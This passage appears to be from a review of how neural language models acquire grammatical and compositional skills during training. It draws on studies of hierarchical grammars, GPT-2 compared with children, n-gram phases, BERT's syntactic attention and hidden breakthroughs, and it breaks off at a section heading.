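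A comparison with convolutional networks gives some evidence on that point. These networks apply the same weights at every position, so one that has learned to recognise a hidden symbol in one place can recognise it everywhere. It can then measure the last token's correlation with the hidden symbols, which is stronger than its correlation with the tokens below them. Each further level should therefore require m times as much data instead of m² times, and the convolutional networks' loss fell at about the predicted rate. A version with separate weights at each position kept pace for the first two steps and then fell behind, with a loss curve much like the transformer's. Learning shallow symbols therefore seems to help convolutional networks learn deeper ones faster. The transformer's slower pace matches the thresholds for correlations with the raw tokens, so the order in which it learns the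 levels may be due more to the data.

The clean steps also depend on all rules being equally common. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart, 2025) made some of the lowest-level rules much rarer than others, as with words in real text. In its theory, a rule that is ten times rarer takes ten times as much data to become usable at the same level. With m = 8, going one level deeper takes 64 times as much data, so a rule more than 64 times rarer than the most common one becomes usable only after the most common one is usable a level deeper, and the stages overlap. The uneven frequencies changed the details of the transformers' learning curves, but not the overall rate at which the loss approached its limit.

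### Shakespeare and Wikipedia

Cagnetta and Wyart conjecture that the link between training-set size and how much context a model can use also holds for real text. They tested this on lines from Shakespeare's plays and on Wikipedia articles, with single characters as tokens. They trained transformers to predict the last character of a block, varying the block's length and the number of training examples.

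For each context length, the loss fell as the training set grew and then levelled off, which took more data for longer contexts. The theory predicts the levelling-off point from the text alone. In the Shakespeare data, the correlation between characters falls roughly as their distance to the power −1.4. The noise falls as the inverse square root of the number of examples, so the number needed to cover a context should grow as its length to the power 2.8, or about sevenfold when the length doubles. For Wikipedia, the exponent is about 3.1, so doubling the length should require between eight and nine times as many examples. When the researchers rescaled the loss curves with these exponents, the curves for different context lengths coincided.

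This is good evidence that more data lets a model use a longer context, but much weaker evidence for hidden levels, because correlations in text can weaken with distance for many reasons and the loss on real text had no visible steps. Cagnetta and Wyart attribute the steps in their artificial data to the fixed tree and to rules that are equally likely and unambiguous. English has none of these properties.

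It is still unclear how well trees of this kind describe real text. Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Tree?*, built a tree-shaped model that learns its hidden features from text, and trained it on simple synthetic stories. For contexts of up to about eight tokens, its predictions were about as good as the best available estimate, but deep transformers did better with longer contexts. The researchers note that this gap may exist only because the new model was poorly optimised.

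### Trees that vary

In the fixed tree, tokens 5 and 6 always have the same parent, so a learner never has to work out where one part ends and the next begins. *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) removes this simplification. Each symbol in its grammars has m₂ rules that produce two symbols and m₃ rules that produce three. The depth L is still fixed, but a string can have from 2^L to 3^L tokens, and many different trees can produce strings of the same length.

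This creates local ambiguity. The tokens "abc" may come from a single three-symbol rule, or "ab" may be one part and "c" the start of another. English has the same problem in a sentence that begins "the complex houses", where "houses" may be the verb. The network's task here is to name the root symbol of a whole string, not to predict a token.

Parley and colleagues propose an algorithm that could solve the task. It measures how strongly each pair and triple of adjacent tokens correlates with the root. Two tokens that are adjacent by chance correlate only weakly with the root on average, so true pairs stand out. True triples are harder to identify, because a true pair next to an unrelated token also correlates with the root. The algorithm therefore subtracts the contribution of the pairs first. It then sorts the true pairs and triples into groups with the same parent, treats the parents as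 new tokens and repeats the process one level up. The researchers prove that, for very large vocabularies, the algorithm recovers the rules if it has exact correlations.

They conjecture that deep networks need about as much data as the algorithm:

P* ≈ (p₂²/2)^(1−L) v m₃ m₂^(L−1),

where p₂ is the probability of a two-symbol rule. If p₂ = 1/2, v = 16, m₂ = 4 and m₃ = 64, this gives about 33,000 strings for L = 2 and about a million for L = 3. The formula is meant to predict how the requirement grows, not exact counts.

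The amount of data convolutional networks needed grew as predicted at low, medium and high ambiguity. In the medium case, with three levels, doubling the vocabulary should multiply the data needed by 32, and the curves for different vocabularies coincided once the researchers adjusted for this. At high ambiguity, where even a perfect learner can't always tell which root is correct, the loss settled at the best achievable value. The prediction also held for transformers in tests at low ambiguity with two and three levels.

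These experiments extend the mechanism to less rigid grammars, but they don't show stages in the loss. For the fixed tree, the theory predicts a single rise in accuracy when a network has to name the root. The hardest step is connecting the lowest-level pairs to the root through the whole tree, and once the network has enough data for that, the levels above are easier. A network predicting the last token first uses a strong clue from the neighbouring token and adds weaker ones later. The same kind of grammar can therefore produce one jump or several, depending on the task.

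### Why both grammar results can hold

Schulz and colleagues note that their work differs from Cagnetta and Wyart's in that their grammars allow recursion and their models predict every token instead of only the last. A third difference, which probably matters more, is that Schulz and colleagues compared separate parts of a string, whereas Cagnetta and Wyart compared levels of one hierarchy.

A grammar could generate strings made of three trees side by side, each with its own rules but the same values of L, s, v and m. By the sample-size argument, a model that predicts the last token of each tree should reach the first level in all three trees at about the same time, and later the second level in all three. The losses for the three trees would fall together, in steps.

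Predicting every token would probably blur the stages without removing them. In the eight-token grammar, tokens 2, 4, 6 and 8 each come directly after a token with the same parent, so a model could improve on them early. Tokens 3 and 7 share a grandparent but not a parent with earlier tokens, and token 5 shares only the root, so a model should improve on token 5 last. A plot of the average loss would hide much of this order, and the curves Schulz and colleagues plotted are totals for whole parts.

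Recursion could also make the stages less distinct. In the Random Hierarchy Model, every level has new symbols and new rules, so a model that knows the rules of one level still has to learn those of the next. In a recursive grammar, the same rule applies at every depth, so a model can learn it from the common shallow cases. This explanation must be incomplete, because the small transformers of Schulz and colleagues handled deeply nested brackets badly.

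Alternatively, their models may have gone through stages too quickly to notice. For a Random Hierarchy Model with only four symbols per level, two rules per symbol and pairs at each branch, the formula gives thresholds of 16, 64 and 256 strings. In batches of eight, that is 2, 8 and 32 training steps. A real network would take longer to use the information in those strings, and their grammars have a different form, but the stages in very small grammars may be too close together to distinguish.

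Schulz and colleagues leave a joint theory to future work, and nobody seems to have published one since. Parley and colleagues cite the Schulz paper when they name recursive rules as a next step, and they also suggest extending their own analysis to next-token prediction. Before anyone develops a joint theory, an experiment could test directly whether parts and levels behave differently. It would train one model on several trees side by side and plot its loss separately for each tree and each range of context.

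## GPT-2 and children: a fixed order with simultaneous starts

Researchers can't calculate a model's KL divergence on English relative clauses, so they use test sentences instead. Evanson and colleagues tested GPT-2 this way and compared the results with speech samples from Hebrew-speaking children. Their models learned grammatical skills in much the same order every time, and nearly all the skills they learned were improving within the first 300 training steps. The evidence for a shared order is good, but it is less clear that the early improvement was in grammar.

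### 48 copies of one model

They trained 48 copies of the 12-layer GPT-2 on WikiText-103, a 181 MB collection of Wikipedia articles. The copies differed only in their random seed, which set the initial parameters and the order of the training text. Training ran for ten passes through the articles, until the loss on held-out text stopped falling.

The models were tested every 100 steps on 96 tests, each made up of hundreds or thousands of sentence pairs. Of the tests, 67 came from BLiMP, a benchmark of pairs that differ in a single point of grammar, and 13 came from Zorro, a similar benchmark that uses words common in speech to children. The other 16, from BIG-Bench, check whether the model makes a verb agree with its subject. The main analysis covers only the 64 tests on which all 48 models scored above 50% by the end of training.

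Evanson and colleagues defined a skill's acquisition time as the step at which a model's smoothed accuracy reached 90% of its final accuracy on the test for that skill. They ranked the tests by acquisition time for each model and compared the rankings. The average correlation between two models was 0.743, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 unrelated ones. When they shuffled one ranking in each pair 1,000 times, the average never reached that value (p < 0.001), so the order isn't just a product of the random seed. However, all 48 models shared an architecture and a training text, so the result doesn't show that other families of models learn in the same order. Liu and colleagues later examined that question.

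Agreement in simple sentences was one of the last tests the models passed, while questions with a long-distance dependency, which should be much harder, were among the first. Evanson and colleagues suspect that their measure caused this. A test with a final accuracy of 95% has a pass mark of 85.5%, but one with a final accuracy of 55% has a pass mark of 49.5%, which a model can reach by guessing. Skills that the models barely learn can therefore appear to be learned early. Final accuracy is probably similar from seed to seed, so some of the 0.743 may reflect stable differences in how well the models learned each skill rather than when they learned it.

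### Improvement within 300 steps

To test whether learning was sequential or parallel, Evanson and colleagues sorted the 64 tests into early, middle and late groups by acquisition time. Across the three groups, 95% of the tests had a positive slope within the first 300 steps, though the groups learned at clearly different speeds (p < 10⁻²³). With 64 sequences of 128 tokens per step, 300 steps cover about 2.5 million tokens, less than 0.3% of the training. If the slopes are real, the model began learning the late skills without first having to acquire the early ones.

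The strength of the 95% result depends on how they calculated the slope, which they don't specify. If the slope is the net change over the first few checkpoints, a flat but noisy curve would pass about half the time, so 95% is strong evidence. If a single rise between neighbouring checkpoints is enough, such a curve would pass more often. With three checkpoints, it would pass five times in six, because three random values fall twice in a row only one time in six.

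Evanson and colleagues also mention that the late group's average curve initially trends downward. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that all three groups improve from the beginning, unless the dip followed a brief rise or ended within 300 steps.

A bigger limitation is that the analysis excluded 32 tests. A pretrained GPT-2 large, with 774 million parameters and 40 GB of training text, scored above chance on 93 of the 96 tests, so at least 29 of the 32 excluded tests involve skills that a larger model can learn from more text. If some skills start to improve only late in training, a short training run would leave them at chance, and this analysis would exclude them. The result covers skills that GPT-2 can learn from 181 MB of Wikipedia, and harder skills might still start late.

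### Better scores without syntax

A model can also get better at a grammar test without learning the grammar. In "the cat of the lady is hungry", the verb agrees with "cat", but a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun, "lady", would also choose "is". Sentences like this are called congruent. In "the cats of the lady are hungry", which is incongruent, matching the nearest noun gives the wrong verb. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of both types, and a model gets 75% of the congruent sentences right and 40% of the incongruent ones. Its overall accuracy is 57.5%, which looks like modest progress in syntax, even though it does worse than guessing on the incongruent sentences, where it needs syntax to choose the right verb.

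Evanson and colleagues scored the two types separately. The hardest structure they tested has a relative clause inside the subject, as in "the keys that the man holds are red". The models never got above chance on the incongruent versions of these sentences, and they only just reached chance on incongruent sentences with phrases like "cats of the lady". Evanson and colleagues still conclude that the models learned the syntax of the first two of the three stages they compared, but by their own description the evidence seems good only for the first.

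Early in training, the models also had a bias towards plural verbs. Accuracy rose sharply on sentences where the plural verb was correct and fell on sentences where the singular was correct. Accuracy on the singular sentences recovered only later. A model would produce this pattern if it first learned that plural forms are more likely in general and ignored the subject. The plural form of most English verbs is also the infinitive ("hold"), so it is probably more common in text. The early slopes on the agreement tests therefore average a rise and a fall that both come largely from a preference for certain word forms, so they are weak evidence of when the models started to learn agreement.

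This bias can't explain everything, because more than half of the 64 tests must come from BLiMP, which covers many phenomena besides agreement. But early gains on BLiMP could partly reflect growing knowledge of words. *Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it* (2025) compared learning curves for words and for BLiMP in models that, like GPT-2, read text as fragments of words. The two kinds of learning were strongly correlated in these models, and much less correlated in models that read single characters. The correlation doesn't show that word knowledge produced the grammar scores, but it makes a general rise in the first few hundred steps harder to interpret.

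The results on incongruent sentences alone could even fit sequential learning, because the models had learned agreement in simple sentences but were still at or below chance on the hardest structure when training ended. These results don't establish sequential learning, though, since a model that starts with a strong bias toward the wrong answer can improve for a long time while its accuracy is still below 50%.

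The 48 copies probably failed because their training text, WikiText-103, was too small. In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) tested pretrained GPT-2 models of four sizes on the same type of sentence. Even the smallest, which has the same 12-layer architecture as the 48 copies, had an error rate of at most 20% on the incongruent versions, so the architecture can learn this skill.

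More text did not fully remove the problem. Lakretz and colleagues added a three-word phrase inside the relative clause, as in "the keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red". All four models then did worse than chance on the inner verb ("holds") in one condition, where a singular noun stands between two plural ones, as in this example. Their accuracy on the outer verb ("are"), which is further from its subject, stayed above chance.

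### A match on three structures

The children's data come from recordings of spontaneous speech at home. Friedmann and colleagues describe 56 children, most of them with about 150 utterances each (Evanson and colleagues give the number as 54). Six children used none of the structures studied, seven used only simple sentences, nine also asked questions with words like "what" and "where", and 34 had reached relative clauses or other embedded clauses. With one exception, children who used a later structure also used the earlier ones. Age did not reliably predict a child's stage. One child had reached the second stage at 18 months, while another was still at the first at 26 months.

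Only three of the models' tests corresponded well to something in these recordings: agreement in simple sentences, in questions and across relative clauses, one for each stage. In 46 of the 48 models, accuracy on these tests passed 55% in the children's order. Evanson and colleagues put the probability of this happening by chance at about 10⁻³⁶, but this treats the 46 matches as independent. The models are near-copies that share an order of learning. Three skills have only six possible orders, so a shared order unrelated to children's would still match it one time in six.

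The match between GPT-2 and children also depends on the 55% pass mark. Under the 90% measure that gave the correlation of 0.743, GPT-2 learns agreement in simple sentences late, and the match may disappear.

The third stage also involved different tasks for the children and the models. A child reached it with any relative clause, such as "another form that I want". The models had to handle a relative clause in the middle of the main sentence, with a full noun phrase as its subject. Friedmann and Reznick found that up to the age of five years and eight months, the children's relative clauses and questions never had one full noun phrase moving past another, as "the keys" moves past "the man" in the earlier example. According to research that Friedmann and colleagues cite, Hebrew-speaking children master such clauses in the middle of a sentence only at around 10 or 11. This makes the models'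 failure on the incongruent versions less surprising, and the failure is weak evidence of whether they had reached the level of a three-year-old.

The recordings show when children use a structure, but comprehension studies suggest that they start learning it much earlier. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (Desai and Nair, 2026) cites evidence that English-learning children are sensitive by about 18 months to the kind of dependency found in questions and relative clauses. In the Hebrew group recordings, the first relative clauses appear at two and a half years.

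Schulz and colleagues cite the GPT-2 study as evidence of "stage-like acquisition" reminiscent of children. The study's finding of a consistent learning order fits that description, but its other main finding, parallel learning, is closer to what Schulz and colleagues found themselves.

The children's stages are also open to dispute. In a handout for a talk at MIT, Bosch (2024) writes that the dominant view is arguably that children acquire the top of the syntactic tree last, and reports support from Hebrew and Brazilian Portuguese for the three-stage version. Bosch also presents a rival approach in which development varies more.

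Frequency could explain much of the order in both cases. Encyclopaedia articles contain few questions, so GPT-2 might learn questions more slowly than statements because it saw fewer of them. For children, Friedmann and colleagues argue that rarity can't explain the late appearance of "why" questions, because children ask them constantly once they start. One child asked 64 in a single recording. But that measures how often children say "why", and a frequency explanation depends on how often they heard it before they started asking.

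### Models with a child's amount of text

Much of the later work has come from the BabyLM challenge, a competition begun in 2023 that limits models to 10 million or 100 million words of training text. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviews this research and finds that models trained on realistic data generally stay below human level on tests of syntax. Replacing other text with more child-like text had mixed effects, which makes the choice of Wikipedia look less damaging to overall scores, though it could still have changed the order of learning.

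Bazin and colleagues also point out that the models train on more words than the limit suggests. Ten passes through 100 million words amount to a billion words of training, whereas a child hears each sentence once. The same applies to the 48 GPT-2 models, which also made ten passes.

An early rise in accuracy can make it look as if a model has begun learning a skill, even if accuracy later stalls or falls. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) tested a model ten times during its first pass through 10 million tokens, and nine more times over the following nine passes. On a supplementary set of BLiMP pairs, accuracy passed 60% after about 7 million tokens and then got worse. On BLiMP itself, it rose slightly early on and then levelled off at a low value. Only the score on pairs taken from dialogue, the kind of text the model was built around, improved steadily throughout.

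Desai and Nair looked inside the network, rather than at accuracy, for a mechanism shared by two constructions that move a phrase to the front of the sentence. Questions such as "who did the teacher like?" are common, while sentences such as "the author, the teacher liked" are very rare. They used 19 checkpoints from the training of a GPT-2 model on the 100-million-word BabyLM text. For each checkpoint, they searched for a direction in the model's internal activity that encodes whether a phrase has moved. They then copied the value along that direction from a sentence with a moved phrase into one without. If the model then predicts the end of the sentence where it previously predicted an object such as "him", the direction plays a causal role in the prediction.

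The results suggest that the two constructions come to share a mechanism, but that this mechanism still depends on the particular words in the sentence. The model also needed far more text than children do. Desai and Nair take 100 million words to be roughly what an English-speaking child has heard by age 12, and children are sensitive to these dependencies more than ten years earlier.

Their checkpoints would also allow a better version of the early-slope test. The first ten are about a million tokens apart, nearly as close together as those of Evanson and colleagues, which are 100 steps, or about 0.8 million tokens, apart. Someone could score the incongruent sentences at each of these ten checkpoints, separately for singular and plural verbs, to see whether accuracy on the harder structures begins to rise before the models have mastered the simple ones.

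## Short contexts first, and gains hidden in the average loss

The 48 GPT-2 models improved on nearly every grammar test within 300 steps, but accuracy alone doesn't show what they had learned by then. Comparisons with the predictions of much simpler models that only count words suggest that language models first learn how common each word is, then how its probability depends on the previous word, and only later how it depends on longer contexts. Cagnetta and Wyart found a similar order in artificial grammars, where correlations weaken with distance.

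Such an order doesn't show that the later stages depend on the earlier ones. Two experiments described below tested whether they do by changing the training, with opposite results.

### From word frequency to longer contexts

An n-gram is a sequence of n words, and an n-gram model predicts the next word from counts of such sequences. A unigram model ignores the context. If "the" makes up 5% of the text, the model gives "the" a probability of 0.05 everywhere. A bigram model uses the previous word. If "lady" occurs 1,000 times and "is" follows it 80 times, "is" has a probability of 0.08 after "lady". A 5-gram model uses the previous four words. It could correctly continue "the cats of the lady" with "are", without any rules of syntax, if "cats of the lady are" appeared often enough in the text.

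Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared more than 1,400 checkpoints with n-gram models of this kind. The checkpoints came from Pythia, a family of open transformers with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, from two sizes of GPT-2, and from 18 small models that the researchers trained, six each of a transformer, Mamba and RWKV. Mamba and RWKV carry an internal state from word to word, somewhat like an LSTM. The n-gram counts came from each model's own training data. The test items were about 78,000 words in web sentences that none of the models had seen in training.

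In every model, the correlation with unigram probabilities peaked first, then with bigrams, and so on up to 5-grams. As the correlation with longer n-grams rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell, and it fell further in larger models.

These correlations are hard to interpret on their own because a common word tends to have a high probability under all the n-gram models. So Michaelov and colleagues also fitted a regression that predicts the language model's log-probability for a word jointly from the word's unigram log-probability, its 5-gram log-probability, and how close its meaning is to that of the preceding words. If the language model had learned only word frequencies, all the weight in the regression would be on the unigram log-probability.

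The weights changed in three phases. In the first, the weight on unigrams rose sharply from about zero, while the weight on 5-grams dipped slightly below zero. In the second, the unigram weight fell and the 5-gram weight rose. In the third, both began to settle. The weight on similarity in meaning appeared early and stayed. When the unigram weight peaked, the three measures explained 86% to 98% of the variance in the language models' log-probabilities, depending on the model. Later they explained less, but still at least half.

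The 5-gram weight stays flat in the first phase, which is better evidence that 5-gram learning starts late than the order of the peaks is. But it doesn't show that a model masters one context length before starting the next, because the regression leaves out bigrams, trigrams and 4-grams. The models also continued to give common words too much probability, so the first stage never fully ended.

All the models went through the phases in the same order, but at different times. Larger Pythia models generally went through them earlier than smaller ones, while the larger GPT-2 went through them later than the smaller one. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the order may come mainly from the task of predicting the next word. The agreement across their three architectures supports this, as the predictions of the 18 small models correlated at 0.93 or more from step 80 onwards. But all the models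 trained on large, mainly English collections of text, so the statistics of the text could matter just as much.

The unigram phase fits the early preference for plural verbs in Evanson and colleagues' models. The steps aren't directly comparable, because a step covered about 8,000 tokens in that study and 500,000 or more in this one.

### Tests on scrambled text

In an earlier study, *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) counted unigrams and bigrams in Pythia's training text, generated nonsense from the counts, and measured Pythia's loss on it at each checkpoint. In the unigram text, every token is independent of the others, so a model predicts it best by ignoring the context, and a model that has learned to expect a noun after "the" will do worse.

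The loss on unigram text reached its lowest point first, and the loss on bigram text soon after, both between about steps 64 and 256. Both losses then rose until about step 1,000. This is what should happen if models learn token frequencies first, then pairs, then longer patterns. But the low points don't show exactly when each next stage began, because a model could already be using the previous token while its loss on unigram text still falls, as long as its knowledge of frequencies improves fast enough to compensate.

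After step 1,000 the losses fell again. Belrose and colleagues attribute this to in-context learning, meaning the model picks up the pattern of a text while reading it, rather than to a return to simple statistics. For the largest Pythia model, they plotted the loss at each position in the nonsense text. At early checkpoints the loss was about the same throughout, but at later ones it was lower towards the end of a sequence, where the model had more text to learn from. In the smaller models, the loss eventually rose again.

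### A simple stage that gets in the way

*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) found evidence, in a small artificial task, that a model doesn't need to learn single-word statistics before it can learn pairs, even if it always learns them in that order. The researchers trained two-layer transformers on sequences built from two or three distinct symbols. In each sequence, the probabilities for the next symbol depended only on the current one (a Markov chain). The researchers drew new probabilities for every sequence, so a model couldn't memorise them and had to estimate them from the sequence so far.

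The best estimate is close to a simple count. If symbol i has occurred N times before and symbol j followed it c times, the probability of j after i is

(c + 1)/(N + k),

where k is the number of symbols. With three symbols, if "2" has occurred ten times and "3" followed seven times, the estimate is 8/13, or about 0.62.

The models went through three stages. They first gave all symbols equal probability. They then predicted each next symbol from how often it had occurred in the sequence, ignoring the current symbol. Finally, they switched abruptly to counting pairs of adjacent symbols, which requires both layers. The first layer attends to the previous symbol, so that each position carries information about the symbol before it. The second layer attends to the positions that follow earlier copies of the current symbol and counts the symbols there. The first layer gets little signal to learn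 from until the second is close to its own solution, which helps explain why the switch was delayed and then sudden.

The researchers then changed the training sequences so that counting single symbols no longer helped. The models learned to count pairs faster, even when tested on the original kind of sequence. So the simple stage probably delayed the correct solution rather than helping the models reach it. The learning curves alone would have looked the same in either case. Edelman and colleagues say only that the simple solution may cause the delay, and their networks were tiny.

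### Syntactic attention in BERT

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) gives better evidence of dependence. It studies BERT, a transformer that predicts hidden words from the words on both sides. Transformers draw on other words through attention heads, which give each of those words a weight. In a trained BERT, some heads specialise in grammatical relations. In "she wrote long letters", one head might link the object "letters" to its verb, "wrote", and another might link "letters" to "long".

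The researchers measured how often the best head for each relation gave the most weight to the correct word. This score jumped during a steep drop in the loss, at around 20,000 to 30,000 steps, and then levelled off. While the loss was still dropping, accuracy on BLiMP, the benchmark of sentence pairs, began its own rise. They located both changes with the formula

break = the t that maximises [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)],

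where f is the score, t the training step and Δ a fixed interval. The formula finds the point where a curve turns upwards most sharply. Chen and colleagues call these points onsets, but a score could improve slowly before its sharpest turn, so they are not necessarily onsets in the sense of the first improvement.

To test whether grammar depends on these heads, they added a term to the loss:

new loss = prediction loss + λ × attention between syntactically linked words.

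A positive λ penalises this attention, and a negative λ rewards it. A separate program identified the linked words. The table shows the results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three runs. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks. The researchers trained each model further on these tasks before testing it.

| Attention between linked words | Prediction loss | BLiMP | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
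| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Penalised for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |

With the penalty on throughout training, neither the jump in syntactic attention nor the sharp rise in BLiMP scores appeared. Chen and colleagues conclude that the attention structure is necessary for handling complex grammar. It does seem necessary for the sharp rise, but less clearly so for grammar as a whole. Guessing gives 0.50 on BLiMP, so the penalised models kept about 70% of the ordinary models' advantage over guessing (0.17 of 0.24). The penalty also made the models worse at predicting words in general, which could explain part of the loss in grammar. However, when the researchers moved the jump in attention to other points in training, the rise in grammar scores still came after it.

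More syntactic attention didn't mean better grammar. Rewarding it left scores on BLiMP, a grammar benchmark, unchanged, and among 25 fully trained BERT models from another project, those with more of it were no better at grammar. A certain amount may be enough. In the rewarded models, BLiMP scores began to rise sharply before syntactic attention had levelled off. Grammar therefore seems to depend on syntactic attention, but it can start improving before that attention has fully developed, which strictly sequential learning would not allow.

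More surprisingly, models penalised for only the first 3,000 steps later developed syntactic attention sooner and more strongly than usual. They also had a slightly lower loss at 100,000 steps, though the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. Penalising models for much longer did lasting harm. Around step 6,000, the penalised models made an abrupt improvement of their own, apparently by using the meaning of distant words instead of nearby syntax. Removing the penalty after that point led to a smaller jump in syntactic attention, and removing it late enough led to no jump. Removing it during the abrupt improvement produced the worst models. Syntactic attention is therefore necessary for some grammatical ability, but it also competes with another useful strategy.

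The penalty seems to have reversed the order in which the models improved at different context lengths. The penalised models first got better at filling in a hidden word within long stretches of text, and later within shorter ones. Ordinary BERT improved at all lengths at about the same time, though its checkpoints may have been too far apart to show whether some lengths improved slightly before others. Michaelov and colleagues tested only models that predict the next word, so the order from short to long contexts may not hold for models like BERT.

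### Many abrupt changes in one smooth curve

BERT's loss fell steeply enough for the change to be visible, but most loss curves are smooth. Learning can still be abrupt when the curve is smooth, because the loss is an average. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) demonstrates this with 64 small tasks, some much more common in training than others. In each task, the network must determine whether the bits at two particular positions in a string differ, and it has to discover which positions matter. The loss on each task dropped suddenly, generally earlier for the common tasks, but the average loss fell gradually, taking about 23 times as long as the drop on a typical task.

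They also tested composite tasks with two parts, one unique to the task and one shared with other tasks. Each part is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the answer is 0 only if both parts are 1. A network that has learned neither part can still learn that the answer is 1 three times out of four, which gives a loss of 0.81 bits (one bit is 0.693 nats). A network that has learned one part can predict the answer with certainty when that part is 0. When that part is 1, the answer is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the average loss is 0.5 bits. In the task they plotted, the loss dropped to about this level when the network learned the unique part, stayed there for a while, and then fell sharply when it learned the shared part.

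Even the order in which the network learned simple and composite tasks depended on the data. When the composite tasks were about as common as the simpler tasks they contained, the network learned the simpler ones first. When the composite tasks were five times as common, it learned most of them first. Minniti and colleagues interpret this as the network finding shortcuts to the composite answers.

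### Splitting the loss by direction

With real text, nobody can list the tasks in advance. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, try to find groups of examples that a model learns together without deciding beforehand what the groups are. They could simply group examples with similar loss curves, but a single example may require several skills that the model learns at different times. Their method, POLCA, therefore splits the loss on each example as well. It has four steps:

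1. At regular intervals during training, find the direction in parameter space along which the loss curves most sharply. Each new direction must be at right angles to the earlier ones.
2. For each example and each direction, estimate how much the model's movement along that direction changed the loss on that example. To a first approximation, this is the slope of the example's loss in that direction multiplied by the distance moved. POLCA adds a small correction for curvature.
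3. Add up these changes over training to get a curve for each example and direction. Discard directions along which the average loss rises, and for each remaining direction, discard the examples whose loss rises along it.
4. For each direction separately, group the examples whose curves have similar shapes.

For instance, suppose the model moves 0.1 along one direction and 0.2 along another, and the slopes of an example's loss along those directions are −3 and 1.4. The first movement lowers the loss by 0.30 and the second raises it by 0.28. The loss falls by only 0.02 in total, so the example's loss curve would barely show either change.

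The main test was three-digit addition, with a three-layer transformer of about 9 million parameters. In 257 + 168, the ones digits add up to 15, so the model has to carry a 1 into the tens. When the researchers grouped the output digits by their ordinary loss curves, the groups mostly matched digit position, and at most 51% of any group involved a carry. Grouping by position alone would give a similar figure, because nearly half of all tens and hundreds digits receive a carry when the numbers are random. With POLCA, 97% of the best group involved a carry. The groups were too large for this to be luck, although the researchers needed to know about carrying to recognise the right group.

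Kangaslahti and colleagues call a breakthrough hidden if it starts after the average loss has levelled off, here after step 1,000. 36% of the POLCA groups had a hidden breakthrough, and none of the groups based on ordinary loss curves did. These figures are less convincing than the discovery of carrying. The researchers use the same formula as Chen and colleagues, which places a breakthrough where the curve turns most sharply, but every curve has such a point, even if it only bends gently. As printed, the formula also finds the end of a drop in loss instead of the start, because a falling curve bends upwards where the fall stops. Unless their code reverses the sign, some of the late breakthroughs may have started before step 1,000.

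With random directions, the best group still consisted of 90% carries, but only 3% of groups had a hidden breakthrough. So carrying seems to be a real pattern in how the model learns, while the number of late breakthroughs depends heavily on how one splits the loss. The researchers consider the best choice of directions an open question.

The total loss on the digits with a carry fell fairly smoothly, and only the contribution from one direction changed abruptly, so a hidden breakthrough is not the same as a sudden gain in performance. Unlike Chen and colleagues, who altered the training in their study of syntactic attention, the researchers did not do so to see whether carrying depends on an earlier skill.

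They also applied POLCA to a model with 40 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group consisted of places where the next word was "to" or "from" after a sentence's first clause. Larger models would be harder to study this way, because the method requires frequent checkpoints and the curvature calculations take a lot of computation.

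When movement along one direction lowered the loss on appositions, such as "my brother, a doctor", it raised the loss on similar phrases that were not appositions, such as items in a list, and vice versa. The harm was usually smaller than the gain. Schulz and colleagues' argument for parallel learning assumes that progress on one part never makes another worse. That assumption could still hold, because it concerns whole training steps, and movement along other directions could cancel the harm. But the result suggests that the assumption may be harder to satisfy in English than in a tiny grammar.

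## Composite tasks in open language models

The 48 GPT-2 models that learned grammar in a similar order all had the same architecture and training text. Liu and colleagues compared models that differ in both. They built some tasks by combining others, so they knew the components of each composite task. The models reached a passing accuracy on the tasks in a similar order, and they passed most composite tasks no earlier than the components. The agreement between models is probably real but smaller than the main figure suggests. The evidence that models learn components first is weaker, because both the scoring and the tasks that the models never learned favour that order.

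The implicit curriculum hypothesis has three parts: a model masters components no later than the composites built from them, different models master tasks in a similar order, and tasks that a network represents similarly have similar learning curves. The first two parts are about when a model masters each task, so they could hold even if every task started to improve at the same moment.

### Tasks built from other tasks

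The suite has 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones. The simple tasks include copying a string of letters, writing the -ing form of a verb, translating single words, naming a country's capital and working out who a pronoun refers to. Some come from a kit of psychological tests published in 1976, such as finding the words hidden in a row of letters. Each composite applies two or three operations to a word, one after another:

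| Composite task | Input | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| -ing form, then capitals | run | RUNNING |
| Plural, then reversal | child | nerdlihc |
| French translation, then first letter | hello | b (from "bonjour") |
| Lower case, then last letter | AFGHANISTAN | n |

"Simple" here only means that the researchers didn't make the task by chaining others, so "3 + 4, then multiply by 2" counts as simple. Every composite task includes an operation on letters, so the results may not carry over to other ways of combining skills, such as using a remembered fact in a calculation.

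The text of the paper names nine models from four families: OLMo-2 with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters; OLMo-3 with 7 billion; Amber and Crystal from the LLM360 project, with 7 billion each; and Pythia with 410 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion. The main results table also includes a tenth, Pythia with 2.8 billion. Liu and colleagues report 45 pairs of models, which requires ten models, but a later comparison of thresholds has 36 pairs, which fits nine. They don't explain the difference, though one extra Pythia model is unlikely to matter much.

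In the main results, a model passed a task when it reached 80% accuracy. Copying and easy pronouns came first, followed by changing single letters to upper or lower case. Next came plurals and -ing forms, then translation, and finally a long series of harder tasks that included many of the composites.

### Components and composites

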